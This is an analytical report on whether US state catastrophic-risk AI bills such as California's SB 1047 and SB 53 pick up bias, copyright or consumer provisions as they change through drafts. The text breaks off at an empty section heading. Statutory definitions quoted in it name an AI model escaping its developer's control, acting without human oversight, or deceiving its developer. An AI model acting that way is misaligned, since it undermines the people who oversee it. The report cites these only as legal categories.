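# Whether Catastrophic-Risk AI Bills Pick Up Bias, Copyright and Consumer Provisions

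## Two kinds of AI law, and the ways a bill can change

Since 2024, legislators in several American states have introduced bills meant to keep the most powerful AI models from causing mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. Some critics predict that as these bills move through a legislature, other interests will attach their own causes, and bills about catastrophe will end up also regulating biased hiring software, the use of copyrighted work, jobs and consumer protection. Anyone can test this prediction by comparing a bill's successive drafts, provided it is clear beforehand which changes would confirm it.

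### Frontier-safety bills and algorithmic-discrimination laws

*Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) cites a count of 589 state bills on private-sector AI in 2025. Two kinds of AI bill matter most for this report.

Frontier-safety bills put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Several later bills are modeled on California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The law's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and carries heavier duties.

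Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet two conditions. A single incident to which the model materially contributed must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, which does not include a fall in share prices. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. This list of causes matters as much to the critics' prediction as the thresholds do. If biased loan decisions cost applicants a billion dollars over several years, that would not be a catastrophic risk, because the losses would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed causes.

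Other bills define their scope a little differently. SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, used the term "critical harm" and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Michigan's HB 4668 relies on spending alone, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of six state bills with international frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The bill covers a model that cost over $5 million in computing if its developer's models cost over $100 million in computing during the past year. CSIS found that every current American frontier bill sets a high harm threshold, at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

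The typical duties are to publish safety documents and follow them. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally about every three months. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to publish only a short report, with facts such as the release date and intended uses. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to a state agency, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.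 In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

Algorithmic-discrimination laws cover decisions about people, such as whether to hire, lend to, house or admit someone. They target unlawful differential treatment or impact caused by an automated system, regardless of the system's size. Colorado's SB 24-205, from 2024, was the first comprehensive state law on such "high-risk" systems, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). It put duties on developers and on deployers, the businesses that use a system on their applicants or customers. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that deployers would have had to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the 2026 replacement mainly requires them to give notice. The replacement covers technology that processes personal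 data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations for use in "consequential decisions".

MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, considered SB 53 novel because it regulates model developers rather than deployers. The two kinds of law can cover entirely different companies. Colorado's law applies to an employer that ranks applicants with a small scoring program, but SB 53 does not. A company that trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research has duties under SB 53 and probably none in Colorado.

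A few legislators try to regulate both kinds of harm in one omnibus bill, as in Vermont's H.341. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that these broad bills were even rarer in 2026 than before.

Three states had frontier-safety laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) appeared that September. Illinois legislators had also filed two close copies of California's law, SB3312 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026) and HB4799 (the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). SB3312 went no further than the Senate, according to its status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026).

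| Bill | Family | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Frontier safety | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | CSIS |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Algorithmic discrimination | Became law in 2024; legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect | Scace |
| California SB 53 | Frontier safety | Became law on September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | AGORA, MultiState |
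| New York RAISE Act | Frontier safety | Governor signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition of later changes; takes effect in 2027 | MultiState |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated decisions | Governor signed it on May 14, 2026; applies to decisions from January 1, 2027 | Constangy |
| Illinois SB3312 | Frontier safety | Returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026 | Illinois General Assembly |
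| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier safety | Became law in 2026; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | BillTrack50 |
| Michigan HB 4668, Massachusetts S. 2630 | Frontier safety | Still in early stages in June 2026 | CSIS |

### How a text changes

A bill's text can change at several points, and the rules differ by state. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* distinguishes author's amendments, which the author proposes, from hostile amendments, which another member proposes over the author's objection. A committee can also vote "do pass as amended", which sends the bill on and recommends that the full house adopt specified changes. If the second house alters the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. If it refuses, a conference committee from both houses works out a single version.

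An author's amendment is sometimes someone else's idea. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists about a dozen late changes to that bill and attributes them to opponents' concerns.

The most drastic change is a "gut-and-amend", or hijack, in which legislators delete a bill's entire contents and replace them with provisions on another subject. On paper, California prohibits this by requiring amendments to be germane, meaning relevant to the bill's subject. The Assembly's version of the requirement, Rule 92, bars amendments that concern a different subject or pursue a different purpose (Micheli 2026, *Is the Bill a "Gut-and-Amend"?*).

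In New York, a bill can still change after the legislature passes it. A governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it in return for a promise that the legislature will soon pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. The RAISE Act went through this process. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government in the state, gives an invented example. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, and the governor agrees to sign if the limit becomes $12,000. The limit is then $2,000 until the governor signs the second bill. The governor and the leaders of both houses negotiate in private, and as far as Reinvent Albany knows, the deal is only a handshake agreement. The chapter amendment also has a different bill number, so a reader who follows only the original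 bill will miss it.

Finally, a legislature can change a law after the governor has signed it by repealing it and enacting another in its place. Colorado did this in 2026 with an act that "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

### Bundling, accretion, strengthening and narrowing

People who say that a bill "grew" may mean quite different things. Four terms keep them apart.

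Bundling means including different subjects in one bill from its first draft. Accretion means adding a provision on a subject outside the bill's stated aim after the bill is introduced. The two can produce identical statutes and differ only in when the provision entered the bill, so one has to check the bill as introduced rather than a summary of the final law. The timing matters because the critics' prediction is about what happens to a narrow bill as it moves through a legislature. Accretion would support that prediction, but bundling shows only what the sponsor wanted at the start.

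A strengthening amendment makes a bill's duties stricter without changing the harm it addresses. In July 2025, an amendment to SB 53 required developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but the bill's subject was still catastrophic risk. CSIS notes that the final text dropped the requirement. Strengthening is easy to mistake for accretion because both make a bill longer and compliance more expensive.

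A narrowing amendment removes duties, covered parties, powers or penalties. The committee analysis of SB 53 includes two examples. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted smaller companies from the heavier duties, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

A single amendment can do more than one of these things, so each clause has to be classified separately. New York's chapter amendment strengthened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, which brings more incidents under it. But it also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

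### A test for a clause

Four questions will sort most clauses:

1. Was the clause in the bill as introduced?
2. Whom does it protect, and from what?
3. If someone deleted the definition of catastrophic harm, would the clause still have work to do?
4. Does it reach people or companies that the bill did not cover before?

Suppose a committee amends a frontier-safety bill to require developers to test models for racial bias in hiring advice. This is accretion, because the clause was added after the first draft and protects job applicants from discrimination, which it would do equally well if the bill never mentioned catastrophic risk. It is accretion even though the clause binds the same developers as the original bill. If the sponsor had included the clause in the first draft, it would be bundling.

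Extending a bill to a new kind of party is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence that the bill's aim has changed. SB 1047 placed duties on operators of computing clusters, who may not build models themselves, but those duties served the bill's original aim. An amendment covering every employer that uses hiring software would serve a different one.

Whistleblower protection is harder to classify because it looks like labor law, and SB 53 puts its whistleblower rules in the state's Labor Code. But the rules cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the law's term for the events that developers must report. The main protection applies when such an employee reports a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the frontier-safety law itself. Without the definition of catastrophic risk, the rules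 would protect little, perhaps a complaint that the company had failed to publish a model's release date. Because the clause protects workers in order to protect the public from catastrophe, adding it late counts as strengthening the bill. Adding a clause that protects any worker who reports any misuse of AI would not count as strengthening.

A bill can also lose a whistleblower clause because the clause is largely redundant. New York's RAISE Act lost its clause before passage, and its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, told MultiState that existing state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct.

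Incident reporting depends only partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois's SB3312 copies California's list of four kinds of critical safety incident, and two of them use the definition: harm from a catastrophic risk coming to pass, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk. The other two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model. These count if they cause even one death or bodily injury, so they would remain if the definition were deleted.

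Whether a clause adds a new subject to a bill depends on whom it protects and from what. An incident-reporting clause that covers stolen or runaway frontier models stays within the bill's subject, because these incidents are earlier or smaller forms of the danger that the rest of the bill addresses, and the reports come from developers whom the bill already covers. That would change if legislators extended the list of incidents to other kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act, as CSIS summarizes it, counts violations of fundamental rights among its serious incidents. An American legislature that added such violations to a frontier-safety bill partway through its passage would be adding a new subject, even if the clause were still labeled incident reporting.

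In a borderline clause, SB3312 and HB4799 would both exempt from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 already exempts the same documents from the California Public Records Act, on the stated ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan are therefore wrong to call the exemption one of the "unique additions" by which states expand on California's model. The Illinois drafters seem to have copied the clause along with the rest, since both bills still mention incident reporting "to the State of California". The two bills differ in one respect: developers would report to the state's emergency-management agency under SB3312 and to the attorney general under HB4799.

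Under the test, the exemption is neither bundling nor accretion, because it was in the first draft, covers only documents that exist because of the bill, and puts no duty on any new company. To add this one entry to the state's list of exemptions, SB3312 reprints the entire list in three versions, because other recent laws were also changing it. The reprints take up about 31 of the bill's 49 pages and include entries on radon, library loans, paint and cannabis. Counting pages or searching for keywords would therefore greatly overstate how far the bill had spread. HB4799 presents a smaller problem of the same kind, because it cites the Illinois Human Rights Act, a civil-rights statute, only to borrow a definition of "artificial intelligence".

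Both Illinois bills contain one real case of bundling. They set up a consortium to plan ILCompute, a public computing cluster for research, modeled on the CalCompute provision in SB 53. Nothing in that section depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. In SB3312, the consortium includes four representatives of labor organizations and four of groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and it must recommend "equitable pathways" to strengthen the technology workforce. This section is the closest the bill comes to labor or consumer policy, and it puts no duty on AI developers.

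The test's weakness is that whether a clause counts as "a different subject" depends on how broadly one describes the bill's purpose, and legislatures are free to describe it broadly. Capitol Weekly, which covers California politics, points out that a majority of the members ultimately decides whether an amendment is germane. In Illinois, SB3312 opens as "An Act concerning safety". The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, has the same short title and much the same definitions, but opens as "An Act concerning business". A child-protection plan fits under "safety", and almost anything a company does fits under "business". Even California's SB 53, which imposes narrow duties, mentions protecting consumers in its preamble.

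The best remedy is to take the bill's purpose from its own definition of catastrophic harm and ignore its title and preamble. This is the strictest reading available, and it favors the critics because anything outside the definition counts as another subject. A bill that shows no accretion on this reading will show none on a looser one. However, the test also flags clauses like ILCompute, which have little to do with the bias, copyright and consumer rules the critics had in mind.

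## The arguments for expecting safety bills to widen

Critics give three main reasons to expect a law about catastrophic risk to end up covering other issues. Supporters of a narrow bill may need allies, who will want their own provisions added in return. An agency that exists to prevent rare disasters may look for other work. Officials and courts may interpret vague phrases to cover harms the drafters never had in mind.

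Bargaining with allies changes a bill before it passes, so its effects should appear in successive drafts. A loosely worded phrase or an agency seeking a wider role changes what a law does after it takes effect, though the text may stay the same. Bill histories can therefore directly test only the coalition argument. It is also too early to test the other two arguments on the new state laws, none of which has been in force for a full year.

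### Allies and their demands

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, its supporters argued about what to try next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether they should join a "popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". Such a bill would combine SB 1047 with rules to satisfy unions, actors, and campaigners on disinformation and AI ethics. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticized SB 1047, discussed the question in his essay "What Comes After SB 1047?". Scott Alexander, who had supported SB 1047, quoted the essay at length and answered it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

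Ball thought the strategy might well work, but hoped that safety advocates would reject it. He warned that their movement could become "just another generic left-wing cause". His example was SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to the campaign, and some of them supported the bill while dismissing catastrophic risk altogether. In Ball's view, they shared a dislike of AI.

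It takes three premises to get from there to a prediction about bills:

1. Fear of catastrophe does not win enough support on its own to pass a bill.
2. The groups that could supply the missing support care mainly about other things, such as jobs, bias or the copying of actors' voices.
3. Those groups will help only if the same bill includes rules they want.

The evidence on the first premise is mixed. By Alexander's count, SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9 before the governor blocked it. Californians favored the bill 62% to 25% in a poll that both sides had worded together. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article, cites a poll from the previous year in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. People may approve of a bill when a pollster describes it but not care enough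 to campaign for it.

The second premise is well supported. SAG-AFTRA and several feminist groups wrote to Newsom asking him to sign SB 1047, as did more than 120 actors and producers, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The bill did not address these groups' central concerns, as The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out, but they seemed to see strategic value in joining the coalition. Alexander thought the union's letter read as if the union would support almost any law against AI, although he saw a more specific interest in existential risk in a later open letter.

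The third premise is the weakest. If Ball is right that the actors like anything that "hurts AI", a bill's sponsors can get their support without adding provisions for them. The union was also backing separate bills on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness, and Newsom signed two of them in 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a replica do a performer's work, and AB 1836 requires an estate's consent before anyone replicates a dead performer. A group that can get its own law has less reason to insist on a clause in another bill. In an interview with Lawfare, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also distinguished the catastrophic risk "that our legislation dealt with" from his constituents' worries about algorithmic discrimination.

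One ally of SB 1047 did get something into the bill. Alexander writes that the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, came from Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit and one of the bill's three co-sponsors, and that "apparently" some kind of deal combined its wish list with that of the safety advocates. This trade fits the coalition argument, but it happened before Wiener introduced the bill, so it was bundling. CalCompute also put no new duty on AI developers. Wiblin's omnibus bill would have been bundling too. Better evidence for the argument would be an amendment that added a digital-replica rule to a frontier-safety bill at about the time an actors' union endorsed the bill.

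Alexander did not deny that allies would want things, but he replied that a coalition does not require full agreement. The United States and its European allies, he argued, had worked with "unsavory socialists" to defeat the Nazis without giving up capitalism or democracy. Ball had suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Alexander answered that the sponsors had already weakened the bill considerably, that large technology companies had ignored the concessions, and that Ball should show that some opponents would accept a still weaker version. Ball himself supported the milder SB 53 in 2025, according to Wiblin's notes on a later interview with him, although Wiblin attributes this to the new capabilities of "reasoning" models rather than to the milder text.

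In September 2025, the commentator Anton Leicht described in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* how other causes might take over a popular safety movement. To recruit many people, safety campaigners would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. A mass movement needs stable demands, but safety policy has to change with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its central demand would by then have been unworkable. They also lack a visible measure of success, like the number of road deaths, to justify changing course. Leicht expected more popular causes, including bias and discrimination, to fill the gap and turn the movement into an "everything bagel" of populist commitments. Legislators could then satisfy the movement with AI rules that did little for safety.

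Unlike Ball's warning, Leicht's argument implies that provisions on catastrophe should shrink as bills take on other subjects. A bill that gained a bias rule and kept all its original duties would be an example of accretion, but not of the takeover Leicht fears.

Transformer argues the opposite, that safety advocates need a broader base. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told the publication that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that the organized groups that show up will shape the result. The article acknowledges Leicht's objection that an "omnicause" could push existential risk out of the final law, but argues that the issue may not get on the agenda without other causes. Both sides expect a broad coalition to affect the content of AI laws, but they disagree about whether the provisions on catastrophe would survive. Neither gives an example of a frontier-safety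 bill that widened this way.

### An agency with too little to do

Ball had made a different argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional while SB 1047 was still before the legislature. It applies to any agency that regulates AI models rather than what people do with them, and his example was the Frontier Model Division that SB 1047 would have created. He asked readers to assume that within 10 to 20 years AI will probably threaten the economic interests of established, politically influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups and from the politicians who listen to them.

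He then imagined what could happen with schools:

1. The legislature creates the Division to guard against catastrophic risks from frontier models. Its staff receive safety paperwork from developers and file it, but have no power to approve models.
2. Catastrophic risks do not appear in the form that the bill's authors expected. The staff have little to do and want to prove their value. (If disasters were common, Ball adds, the FBI and the state attorney general would take on much of the work anyway.)
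3. Parents start using AI to teach their children at home, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and lay off employees. The teachers' unions, which are among the most powerful political groups in California, treat this as an emergency.
4. The AI tutors probably run on frontier models, because large general models tend to beat specialized ones over time. The Division therefore already regulates the models that are replacing teachers.
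5. Legislators and unions ask whether the tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what they do when a child asks how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over most of this, but it has the expertise, and its budget could be at risk.
6. The staff take another look at the developers' safety certifications. Experts disagree about best practice and the legal standard is one of "reasonable" assurance, so it is easy to find fault. The Division or the attorney general sends a stern letter, demands internal records or sues.
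7. In the next session, legislators reward the Division with more staff and wider authority.

Only the last step changes the text of a law, through a new bill. Someone comparing every draft of SB 1047 could not predict these steps, except perhaps from the powers the bill gave the Division at the start.

Ball did point to one such power, the Division's authority to change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models. In the version he was discussing, the $100 million threshold applied only to a developer's original model. If someone trained a covered model further for a particular purpose, the new version could be covered regardless of cost if that fine-tuning used enough computation. Ball saw no reason why the Division could not set a separate computing threshold for education or legal services. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes proposed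 amendments that would have let the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. This power would have extended the law to more models without changing the harms that developers had to prevent. The legislature removed the Division from the bill in August 2024.

One of several objections readers raised in the comments on Hyperdimensional was that slippery slopes "can often slip both ways". Technology companies also have lobbyists and money, and could threaten to leave California unless the Division did nothing. Ball replied that leaving would not help, because SB 1047 applied to anyone who distributed a model in the state. But he agreed that the industry might well capture the Division, since fees from AI companies would pay its staff, and he considered this an equally serious risk. That concession weakens his prediction, because if teachers' unions and AI companies both pressure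 the agency, his two assumptions do not settle whether it will do too much or too little.

Another reader shared Ball's concerns but was more afraid of having no law at all. The reader argued that if there is a scandal, perhaps because someone modifies a model to produce racist output, an existing agency will make small concessions to show that it is responding. If there is no agency, politicians will call for a new law and, in a panic, will probably pass one that is broader and worse. Ball thought this reasonable but said there were much cheaper precautions than a permanent agency. The reader's argument implies that a narrow law makes a broad one less likely, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. Testing this would require following states with and without frontier-safety laws through several scandals.

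Other commenters questioned whether the widening would be so bad. A supporter of SB 1047 already expected regulatory capture and considered it acceptable in exchange for protection against catastrophe. Another commenter asked what was illegitimate about checking whether a school's AI is biased. Both objections concern how much agency drift would matter, not whether it happens.

When a reader asked how to avoid the problem, Ball recommended leaving narrow interventions to the attorney general or other law enforcement bodies. He objected that SB 1047 would create "people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day". By that standard, SB 53, which the attorney general enforces, carries less risk than New York's RAISE Act, which sets up a dedicated oversight office. How that office acts over the next several years will test Ball's argument better than any draft bill.

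### Words that stretch

A law can also widen through interpretation. Officials under pressure to deal with a problem that a statute does not name may claim that one of its general phrases covers the problem. Courts may accept that reading or take years to reject it, and in the meantime companies may change their behavior to be safe.

Some critics of California's SB 1047 argued that its open-ended wording could reach misinformation. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an early version listed four harms that made a model's capabilities "hazardous". The first three were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. The fourth was "other comparably severe threats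 to public safety and security". The critics objected to similar wording in a later version, "other grave harms". They imagined a governor who sees an offensive AI-generated political image, declares it a threat to democracy and orders the attorney general to act.

The main objection is that "comparably severe" limits the catch-all phrase to harms on the scale of mass deaths or half a billion dollars of damage. Courts also often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, so a misleading picture would be very hard to include. Some critics fell back on a weaker claim, that the state would issue guidance mentioning misinformation and that cautious developers would follow it. This is more plausible, but nonbinding guidance would not by itself make developers liable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such catch-all.

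In the Foundation for American Innovation's *California’s Push to Regulate AI goes too Far* (2024), Samuel Hammond identified a different kind of vagueness in SB 1047. At that point, the bill covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, at least ten times more than any model then in use. It also covered models that could be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks or had "otherwise similar general capability". Regulators would decide what "similar" meant, so a startup's small but capable model might be covered even if it was far below the computing threshold. Hammond wanted legislators to delete this language because he thought startups' worries about "mission creep" were valid.

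The creep he described would bring in more companies without adding new subjects. A startup caught by the clause would have had to guard against the same catastrophes as a large developer, with no new duties on bias or copyright. Hammond's comments on the word "hazardous" come closer to describing a change of subject. He wrote that the vision capabilities that help a visually impaired person could also help a killer drone find its target, so one could conceivably call even basic vision hazardous. But the harm in that example is still an attack with a weapon.

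A bill's drafts show whether legislators added or removed phrases that someone might later interpret more broadly, but not whether anyone will try to do so or whether a court will accept that interpretation.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later debate concerns a slippery slope in general, and it is not always clear what outcome is feared. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, had already set out what he considered the only sensible version of many technology leaders' case against that bill. In this version, the bill is a "stalking horse" whose contents are irrelevant. Once legislators accept that people worried about catastrophe deserve a hearing, those people will keep demanding more until they have killed the industry. Aaronson replied that the same argument would count against any AI regulation. The argument also does not cover bias or copyright,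 since the people demanding more are still the ones worried about catastrophe.

Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, though Anthropic supported it. OpenAI warned legislators that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. CEQA looked like a simple requirement to keep development from harming the environment, but in Albergotti's account it led to long legal battles that left the state struggling to do much of anything. One of Ball's readers had made the same comparison, joking about lawsuits that treat noise from college students as pollution. CEQA supports the elastic-wording argument because it shows how far litigation can extend a law with a modest purpose, but it offers little evidence about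 whether bills gather new subjects before they pass.

Albergotti had also heard that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason for a federal block on state AI regulation. But the White House's best-known complaint about bias rules concerned a different law. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI, said that state regulation was encouraging "woke AI". According to the news site MeriTalk, he was referring to Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law, which he thought would force developers to build a "DEI layer" into their models. He said that SB 53 was not bad by itself, but that trouble would come when startups had to follow different reporting rules in every state. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* also reports that he attacked the Colorado law. Sacks predicted that, without a federal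 standard, Democratic states would drive bans on algorithmic discrimination. But states could pass those bans in separate bills, without adding bias clauses to frontier-safety bills.

Sacks came much closer to Ball's regulator argument in July 2026, on the All-In podcast episode *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would test frontier models before release. Sacks, who said he was speaking only for himself, preferred this to a new government agency and said he could potentially support it on five conditions. One was that it deal only with catastrophic risks, by which he meant cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He did not want it to become a "speech regulator" that dealt with disinformation or microaggressions. Like Ball, he evidently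 thought such a body might expand into other subjects unless its founders prevented it, but he was discussing a future institution and gave no example of a bill that had expanded in this way.

He also worried that Anthropic would treat Hassabis's proposal as an "opening bid" and then seek an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which he said takes five to nine years to certify an entirely new aircraft design. Such an agency could delay new models for years while still dealing only with catastrophic risk, so a bill that moved in that direction would be an example of strengthening rather than widening.

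## SB 1047: extra subjects in the first draft, then cuts

California's SB 1047 is a good test of the coalition argument because it went through many drafts before the governor vetoed it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions: the bill Senator Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024, ten amended versions, and the enrolled text of September 3 that went to the governor. The first draft already covered subjects other than catastrophe, including the price of computing power. Legislators later tightened the safety duties, then relaxed many of them and dropped the pricing rules. They also made two small additions that count as accretion, but neither regulated algorithmic discrimination or copyright.

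### The first draft

SB 1047 was introduced as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol. It could not start training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model to cause a critical harm.

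The bill required companies that ran large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. These rules all served the bill's stated aim, but three other provisions did not depend on the definition of critical harm.

The best known extra subject in the first draft was CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant for research into the safe deployment of large models and for "equitable innovation". The state's Department of Technology would hire consultants to create it. This section would take effect only if the legislature funded it in a budget.

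Another section would have required developers that sold access to covered models, and operators of computing clusters, to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule". It also would have barred them from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in deciding prices or access. On its face, the bill's penalty of up to 10% of a model's development cost applied to any violation of the chapter, so a developer could have faced it for failing to publish its prices.

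The third provision was a single line in the Frontier Model Division's list of tasks. Besides watching for safety risks, the Division was to monitor "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models".

All three provisions count as bundling because they were in the bill from the first day. Wiener announced the two larger ones. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* describes both CalCompute and the duty to "provide transparent pricing and avoid price discrimination".

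### The co-sponsor's interest

Both provisions suited the bill's co-sponsor Economic Security California Action (listed as Economic Security Project Action in the committees' lists of supporters). Its director, Teri Olle, complained in the press release that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market and presented a public cloud as part of the solution. This fits Scott Alexander's account that the group came up with the idea for CalCompute.

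The group also defended the pricing duty at length in a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in its April analysis. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. They also owned businesses further up and down the supply chain, so they could offer some competitors better prices or deals than others. The group said this put startups that none of these companies owned at a disadvantage. Wiener gave a similar reason for the duty, that smaller developers should have the same opportunities as larger ones. This doesn't prove that the group proposed the duty, but the duty was clearly part of its competition agenda and had little to do with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's concern about catastrophe.

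If the extra provisions were meant to win wider support, they had limited success. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute but continued to oppose the bill.

The bill's history before February is harder to judge. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that he had published a detailed outline in September 2023 to gather feedback. Interest groups therefore had about five months to ask for changes before the first official draft. The accretion test starts with that draft, so it would count anything added during those months as bundling. This matters for the coalition argument because bargaining over a bill may be easiest before it is introduced.

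### What "discrimination" meant

The word "discrimination" appeared in SB 1047's pricing section, which protected customers who wanted to buy access to a model or computing cluster, not people about whom a model made decisions. A cloud company that charged a rival startup more than its own subsidiary might have violated the section, but a landlord whose screening software ranked Black applicants lower would not have. The section also prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful.

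SB 1047 and Colorado's SB 24-205 put different duties on different companies, but people understandably grouped SB 1047 with algorithmic-discrimination laws like Colorado's. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, wrote in July that SB 1047 followed in the footsteps of SB 24-205, which is true of the dates.

The table below applies the test to the main changes. It leaves out the question about newly covered companies, which seldom affects the result here. Where a change removed or relaxed a duty, the third column shows who benefited.

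| Text | Clause or change | Whom it protects or benefits | Would it work without the definition of critical harm? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | CalCompute | Researchers and startups that lack computing power | Yes | Bundling |
| February 7 | Uniform prices and no unlawful discrimination in price or access | Customers and smaller competitors | Yes | Bundling |
| February 7 | State monitoring of markets for AI models | Buyers and competitors | Yes | Bundling |
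| March 20 | Cloud operators may give discounts to public and academic users | Public bodies, researchers and cloud operators | Yes | Narrowing |
| June 5 | A $100 million cost test replaces a test of similar performance | Developers of cheaper models | No | Narrowing |
| June committee amendments | End of the limited duty exemption | The public, from critical harm | No | Strengthening |
| June committee amendments | Mandatory audits by third parties | The public, from critical harm | No | Strengthening |
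| June committee amendments | State power to update computing thresholds | The public, from critical harm | No | Mainly strengthening |
| After the June committee analysis | Internal channel for reporting violations of "any other law" | Employees, and anyone whom the violation harms | Yes | Accretion, small |
| After the June committee analysis | Seats for labor and consumer advocates in planning CalCompute | Workers and consumers | Yes | Accretion, small |
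| August amendments | End of the pricing duty | Developers and cloud operators | Yes | Narrowing |
| August amendments | No Frontier Model Division or perjury penalty; "reasonable care"; $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Developers | No | Narrowing |
| August amendments | Public release of safety protocols and audit reports | The public, from critical harm | No | Strengthening |

### Spring: clearer definitions

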